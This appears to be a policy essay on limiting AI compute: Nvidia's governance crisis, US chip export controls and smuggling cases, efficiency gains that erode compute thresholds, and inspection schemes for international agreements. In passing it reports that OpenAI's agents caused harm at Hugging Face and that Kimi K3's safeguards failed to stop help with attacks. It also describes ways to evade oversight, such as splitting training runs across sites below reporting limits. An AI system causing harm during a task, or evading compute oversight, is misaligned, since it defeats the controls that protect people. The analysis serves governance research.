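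The board had accepted the resignation unanimously and told investors that Huang would not return. Nvidia's shares then fell, pulling down the wider market. Hindustan Times put the fall at about 30%, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* put it at 24%. Over the weekend of 21–22 November, President Trump, Vice President Vance and other officials passed on assurances from the attorney general to board members. On Monday the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Its announcement acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" (Tatlow, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*).

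Huang denied that the president had pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that persuading the board was easy once the shares began to fall, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The board needed to know that Huang posed no security risk, and only the government could credibly tell it that, although the falling share price might have brought him back without any calls from Washington. The administration thus got a result it had no legal power to order from a company it did not own.

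It used this influence mainly for economic ends. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump said the country needed Huang's leadership for the success of Nvidia and the American economy. Hindustan Times reports that Trump and Vance also valued him as a champion of American open-weight models in the competition with China. None of the reported reasons concerned frontier AI safety, and open-weight models are the hardest to withdraw if they turn out to be dangerous. Trump did tell Nvidia to keep investigating whether it had complied with export controls.

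Pressure from Congress pushed Nvidia toward stricter controls. It announced the compulsory location software the day before Huang began three days of hearings, at which its top lawyer, Tim Teter, also testified. After Teter's session, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia had probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia also created new compliance posts, but it seems to have weakened one within a week. On 23 November it said that a new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. By 30 November the officer was to report to Huang as well as the board.

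Nvidia also influences the government. In December 2025 Huang met Trump and Republican senators to argue for selling competitive chips to China (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). At about the same time, Congress planned to drop limits on such sales from the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia's lobbying, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Huang also testified that the White House had asked Nvidia for a donation, reported to be $25 million, towards a new ballroom.

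So the suppliers are better described as following orders than as guarding safety, although they lobby hard over what the orders should be. Huang told the Senate on 3 December that the government "sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", as Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reported. A government that wanted to withhold compute from a reckless lab could probably make the suppliers do it, but Washington has so far given such orders mainly to hold back China.

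## What chip export controls show about holding hardware back

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. This is the largest attempt so far to control AI hardware, and it has strong legal powers behind it. The controls have a different purpose from a safety regime, but a regime that relied on withholding compute would probably face evasion and political pressure similar to what they have faced.

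### Four years of changing rules

The US rules of October 2022 required a licence to send China advanced chips or the machines for making them. They covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the data-exchange test with one based on performance per unit of chip area. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

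In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required export licences worldwide. In May, days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration also changed its policy on sales to China several times. In April it restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it allowed sales again. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% of the money going to the US government (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

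By contrast, the rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes to China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers who file monthly reports can still ship to these countries without a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The rule also restricts chips for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

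### How a control works and where it leaks

A control begins with a definition of the product. The Commerce Department measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

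The November rule applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a company at this limit would need almost 13 months to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit therefore makes frontier training impractical, but a company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked data centres to serve its customers.

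The seller of a controlled chip applies for a licence and names the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Sellers must also look into suspicious customers, and inspectors can visit afterwards to check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and individuals risk up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China at a $50 million profit. By Becker's reasoning, a $200 million fine deters this sale only if the chance of paying it is above 25%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) guesses that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, and detection often does not lead to a fine. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but mainly for people whom American authorities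 can arrest.

Smuggling often begins with a legal sale. A shell company outside China orders servers, claims it will use them, and passes them to a broker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to the indictment, the company that ordered the servers lacked the capacity to store or use so many.

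A buyer's address also gives little indication of where the chips end up. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of this trade is legal, since companies often order in one country for delivery to another, but it makes smuggling easier to hide.

Chinese companies also got around the controls through remote access, but this was generally legal. They could not import the best chips, but they could rent them in Southeast Asia. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. As the November rule approached, Chinese companies hurried to reserve overseas capacity, and Nvidia lobbied against the rule (The Tech Portal,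 *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, may have been involved in both smuggling and legal renting. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to suspect smuggling, but it does not establish that the missing processors went to China.

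The official record describes the investigation of Megaspeed more clearly than the alleged crime. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. In February 2025, Singapore began a separate inquiry into possible false declarations. American investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and officials from both countries inspected it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

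On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List. They now need a licence to receive US exports, and the department will probably refuse it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A listing requires much less proof than a conviction. The authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed when they described the investigation in mid-November, as Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* noted. The company says it obeys US export law.

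Other parts of the story are also unproven. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, found a complicated set of owners who "may have ties" to China. American officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang, whose reported affair with Nvidia's chief executive drew public attention to the case. The attorney general has said investigators have reached no conclusion.

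The government's delay is easier to establish. The government blacklisted Megaspeed only after the scandal, seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to the company, even though an Entity List entry, unlike Nvidia's private list, binds every supplier of US technology. A safety regime that had to cut off a dangerous lab would have to act faster.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell. The two totals should agree, since every smuggled chip must leave a legal channel and reach a buyer. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is fairly close for such uncertain data.

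Epoch AI's combined median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. But Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the chips in the public allegations, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, covered 2024 alone and was even less certain.

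The US government also approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in the six months from December 2025, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Chinese companies and their suppliers had asked for 3.4 million. About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

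| Quantity | Figure | Source | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted or missing chips in public allegations, 2024–25 | About 282,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI | Courts had not tested most of the claims by April 2026 |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI | Excludes computing power rented abroad |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | CNAS | Counts chips of different speeds equally |
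| H200s and similar AMD chips approved for Chinese firms, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 chips | House committee, in The Straits Times | Approvals, not deliveries |
| Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI | A forecast for the full year |

An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have added more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. Very few seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments.

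So the approvals are evidence of how far Washington was willing to loosen its policy, but not of how much compute China gained. American rules were only part of the reason for the low sales, because China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on the chip in 2025.

### Did the controls work?

The case for the controls is based on the hardware gap between the United States and China. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre.

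Huawei cannot easily close the gap with Nvidia by making more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed Huawei would make 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, far above most public estimates. The total computing power of those chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's output to 2%, because Nvidia is also making more and faster chips.

Controls further up the supply chain explain much of this. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. A ban on finished chips alone would have given Chinese buyers a reason to switch to Huawei, but the limits on machines and memory restrict how many chips Huawei can sell them.

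Critics of the controls argue that they encourage China to replace American technology. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and reportedly used them for some of its training. But "training" can mean either the compute-heavy first stage or much lighter work afterwards, as Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Chinese substitution is real but still small in terms of compute. It is hard to say how much of it the controls caused, since the Chinese government wanted domestic chips anyway.

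The controls have limited China's compute much more clearly than they have limited what its labs can build. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reported that Chinese models were catching up despite the shortage of hardware, but suggested that the controls might matter more later, as training moved to larger clusters. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, China would need about 300,000 of the Huawei chips then available, and would have to power and connect them all.

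The critics have a stronger case about retaliation, because China has used its control of rare earths to weaken American control of chips. In September 2025, Washington extended its blacklist to firms owned by companies already on it. In October, China broadly limited exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for electronics and weapons. The two governments later suspended both measures under a truce (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said that the US needed to resume chip sales to restart rare-earth shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

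The November rule has renewed this threat. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to end in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The dispute could also make talks on AI safety harder.

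### What Congress is adding

By 4 December 2026, three further controls were close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, and the president had to sign it.

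The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips abroad, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventory. An earlier version, which a House committee passed in March, would also make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking before it began requiring location software for some foreign customers.

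The AI Overwatch Act would block China from buying chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas. Under the Match Act, the United States would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and impose its own controls directly if negotiations fail. Analysts expect China to object most strongly to the Match Act, and the evidence on Huawei suggests this act would also have the largest effect.

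The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act. The November rule restricts the supply of chips to a data centre, whereas this bill could let the Commerce Department license the rental of computing power itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Another bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information brings in. It addresses the low chance of detection, which larger fines alone would not change.

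### Controls on who gets chips

None of these rules requires a buyer to use the chips safely. A Chinese lab with excellent safety testing faces the same limit as a careless one, because the limit depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that officials who review sales to China must also consider whether those sales would take chips away from American customers. That requirement protects American supply but does not address whether the buyer can control its models.

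The unenforced rule of January 2025 covered chips and also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. The November rule formally repealed the restrictions on models, which would have controlled where the models could go but not how well labs tested them.

The seriousness of the leaks depends on what the controls are for. Losing 3% of the world's AI compute to smuggling barely reduces the overall American lead. But 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for about forty clusters of 16,000 chips, each able to train a model at the EU's threshold in about 18 days. Smuggled chips are probably too scattered to form such clusters, since many sellers trade only dozens or hundreds at a time. Still, a safety regime that had to prevent even one dangerous training run would need much tighter controls than one meant only to slow a country down.

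Strict controls can also make China's remaining compute use harder to see. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US cannot know how China uses its compute without some system for checking customers. A cloud company in Malaysia can record how much compute a Chinese lab rents and cut off its access. Nobody outside China can track or cut off the use of a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. For safety, supervised renting may therefore be better than a ban, although it would give Chinese labs more computing power and would depend on cloud companies being honest about their customers.

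Since 2025, the same administration has restricted exports of the H20, allowed them, approved exports of the H200 in return for a payment, and then tightened the rules on remote access after a scandal. Labs and foreign governments would have little reason to trust a safety rule that officials could trade away so easily.

Some of the checks used in export control could still be useful for safety. The November rule makes sellers and data centres find out who ultimately owns a customer and add up the computing power it receives across linked sites. A safety regulator would need much the same information to spot a large undeclared training run. But export law generally does not apply when Nvidia sells chips to an American lab for use in Texas, so Congress would have to pass a different law to make that lab's chip supply depend on its safety record.

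## How fast a limit on compute loses its effect

A law that tied every lab's chip supply to its safety record would still weaken over time if it set a fixed limit on compute. Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute, so the same chips produce a more capable model each year.

Epoch AI's figures show how newer, more capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one number, while GPT-4 scores 126. Kimi K2.5 also comes close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier and which scores 150. OpenAI may have used eleven times as much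 compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

### How researchers measure the gain

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Despite its name, it includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

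C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the amount that capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

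The three Llama families imply very different values of k, so the plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, has published a higher estimate. Its Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a lab first reaches it. For each of several capability levels, the team identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year,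 and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

The results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is a good reason to distrust any one of them. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models do more of their computation while answering, which measures of training compute leave out. The post's overall forecast is lower, at 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

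The sixfold and 20-fold estimates partly measure different things. The sixfold estimate, from a team led by Anson Ho, excludes models that learned from a stronger model's outputs, while MIRI's 20-fold estimate includes them. MIRI's catch-up rate is therefore probably the better guide to how soon other developers can reproduce a dangerous capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho later gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

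### What this does to a threshold

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in

t = ln 10 / ln g years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, a tenfold fall takes 2.303 / 1.792, or about 1.3 years. After a tenfold fall, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, California's threshold, would need only 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold.

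| Yearly gain | Basis | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimate for 2012–2023, without later refinement of models | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 | 12 months | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 20× | MIRI team's overall forecast | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²³ |

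A fixed threshold still covers the leading labs as long as their training runs keep growing. But it increasingly misses developers a year or two behind them, whose models would have alarmed regulators when the threshold was set. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, California would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering the same capability. The law would then apply to far more developers, most of them well behind the frontier. The European Commission can avoid this problem by designating models below its threshold, but only if someone tests those models.

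The number of developers able to reach today's frontier grows for the same reason. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a sixfold annual gain, the same capability would take about 5,400 such chips after one year and about 900 after two. The November 2026 export rule sets its limit at about 750 H100s. After about 2.1 years at a sixfold annual gain, or 3.4 years at a threefold gain, that many H100s could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days.

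Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would divide the cost of a given capability by about 8.5 each year. In one of the paper's examples, training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

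These projections may overstate how fast a strict cap would weaken, because some efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers also found that the biggest past advances had required large amounts of compute to develop and confirm.

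So a cap that stopped training runs from growing might also slow the progress that undermines it, while a threshold that only triggers paperwork would not. But Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap on compute would do less to slow improvements in data.

### Open-weight releases

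Limits on training compute no longer matter to someone who downloads an open-weight model, because it has already been trained. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks, one of which involves a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20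 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attack, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from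 helping with attacks.

Open-weight release weakens control more than any other way around a limit on training compute. Users can remove the safeguards, as AISI points out, and once the weights are public, chip controls can restrict only how many copies someone runs. To prevent models from spreading this way, a government would need a rule about publishing them.

### Learning from a stronger model

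A lab with little compute can also train its model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which matters if that skill is dangerous.

Training a model on a larger model's outputs works less well as the trained model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model uses 37 billion parameters at each step and scored 79.8% on a mathematics test. Models trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

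A fivefold saving equals about 11 months of progress at a sixfold yearly gain, so this route weakens compute control considerably but doesn't defeat it. It also depends on access to the stronger model, which the leading lab can restrict without involving chips, by checking customers or keeping the model to itself. Enforcement would have to be quick, because about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's ability, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

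### More compute at run time

Since late 2024, labs have improved models by letting them reason at length before they answer. A threshold based on training compute does not count the compute used for this reasoning, so a model below the threshold can perform like a larger one if its user pays for more tokens.

A single use of a model takes far too little compute for anyone to notice. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion active parameters would need 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process that many. This is about two days' work for one chip, so an attacker with a few chips could make several attempts a week.

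Running millions of agents, however, requires large data centres, so control over chips still limits widespread use. But regulators would have to measure more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers from the falling prices of open models that methods for running models are also improving, by about threefold a year. More compute at run time therefore badly weakens a training threshold but weakens control over the supply of chips much less.

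### Training across several sites

A developer could also split one training run among distant data centres to keep each one below a reporting limit. Constantly exchanging data between the sites would be slow, but the developer can let each site train alone for many steps before combining the results. This usually makes training somewhat less efficient.

Even without that loss, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need 43 sites with 750 chips each. After a year in which efficiency improved sixfold, eight such sites would be enough for the same capability, so efficiency gains also make hiding easier. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team examined whether covert training of this kind could undermine an international pause, but how well it would work at frontier scale remains uncertain. Such training mainly weakens inspection. The developer still has to obtain all the chips, so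 purchase records remain useful, except where smuggling has left gaps.

### Does control buy time?

Efficiency gains also help the labs with the most compute. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer reach a higher one with the same budget. Suppose a model becomes able to break into power stations once it passes a certain level. The biggest spender develops such a model first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually a small group, by which time the biggest spender's models are well beyond that level.

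A government that watches only the largest users of compute would therefore usually see a new danger before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the "critical period", when governments can prepare defences and restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. Its length depends on how much more compute the leader has. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind. If the follower's compute also tripled every year, the delay would shrink to ln 10 / ln 18 years, or just under 10 months. Preventing this follower from adding chips would therefore lengthen the delay by nearly six months.

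The record since 2023 supports the claim that compute decides who leads. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index in that period came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of GLM-5.2) combined. The jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 also appeared first in models from labs with a great deal of compute.

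Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, though. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about 86 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower. A regulator that watched only the largest training runs could miss a more capable model trained with less compute.

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders, but four to seven months is a short time for a government to act, as the slow blacklisting of Megaspeed showed. The lab that first reaches a dangerous capability may also fail to recognise the danger, or may cause the harm itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

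A long pause would use up the lead. Pilz and colleagues accept that pausing works only while few developers can build the dangerous model, and that the access effect steadily increases the number who can.

Whether a delay of a few months is enough depends on the danger. Defenders can use a stronger model to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, however, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one, so a compute limit that only delays this danger would give little protection.

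## How rival states could check an agreement by counting chips

A government that slows its own labs must also consider labs abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the earlier model of labs in one country. The rival starts six months behind, develops at full speed, and overtakes labs that follow the very slow common rule after about 13.6 months. The slowest constant pace that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes takes about 0.85% of its compute. At that pace, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 72%, not much below the 80% in an unrestricted race between the two countries, and most of the danger comes from the rival.

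The leading country therefore has a strong reason to want an agreement, but it would take a serious risk by keeping to one that its rival was secretly breaking.

### Why states have to check for themselves

Labs in the same country can leave much of the checking to their government. California and the Federal Trade Commission have subpoenaed OpenAI, and a court can punish a company that hides records. No court can make the United States or China open a data centre to inspection, so each would have to find the other's breaches itself, or through inspectors both had agreed to admit, and then decide alone how to respond.

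A state also gains little from being the only careful one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. A country that secures its own version weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from other countries' versions.

An agreement can treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, as nuclear safeguards agreements do. This makes cheating harder to hide but doesn't stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

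### From declared chips to hidden sites

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that a country's declared uses of compute are what it claims and checking for any large undeclared use. A scheme that does both would have five steps.

Each country begins by declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and what they are used for. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out home computers and most companies. Ordinary chips are a poor way to get around such a limit. An H100 costs about $40,000, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that hundreds of small chips work together far less well than their combined speed suggests.

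Inspectors then count the chips and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such visits could start immediately if countries granted access. Fewer visits would be needed if chips could prove their own location, and Nvidia's location software for foreign cloud companies is a first step towards that capability.

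The next task is to account for what the chips did. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 90 days they can perform

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the declared jobs add up to 3.0 × 10²⁶, about 4% is missing, enough for a secret training run above the EU's threshold. Inspectors who estimated the work from electricity use would need meters and calculations accurate to within 4% to notice the gap.

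Inspectors could check whether a declared training run was genuine by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model during training. On a small cluster that both sides trust, inspectors would train one of these copies further with the declared data and code, and the result should match the next saved copy. If it doesn't, the declaration is false. Researchers still need ways to detect data and code that a developer has designed to pass this check. Once inspectors know they have the real model, they can test it for dangerous abilities.

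The last step is to search for undeclared sites using satellite images, intelligence and reports from employees. This may be the hardest step because smuggling means nobody has a complete list of chips. A country that wants to cheat will do so at the step where it is least likely to be caught, so a perfect count at declared sites adds little if inspectors can't find the undeclared ones.

### What exists and what is missing

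Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. A complete version of any one layer could in principle check compliance by itself, so using several would protect against failures.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the other's chipmakers, and insecure chips may need replacing | Basic security features are common, but their use for verification is unproven |
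| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips after more research |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the work | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Needs research, manufacturing and installation |
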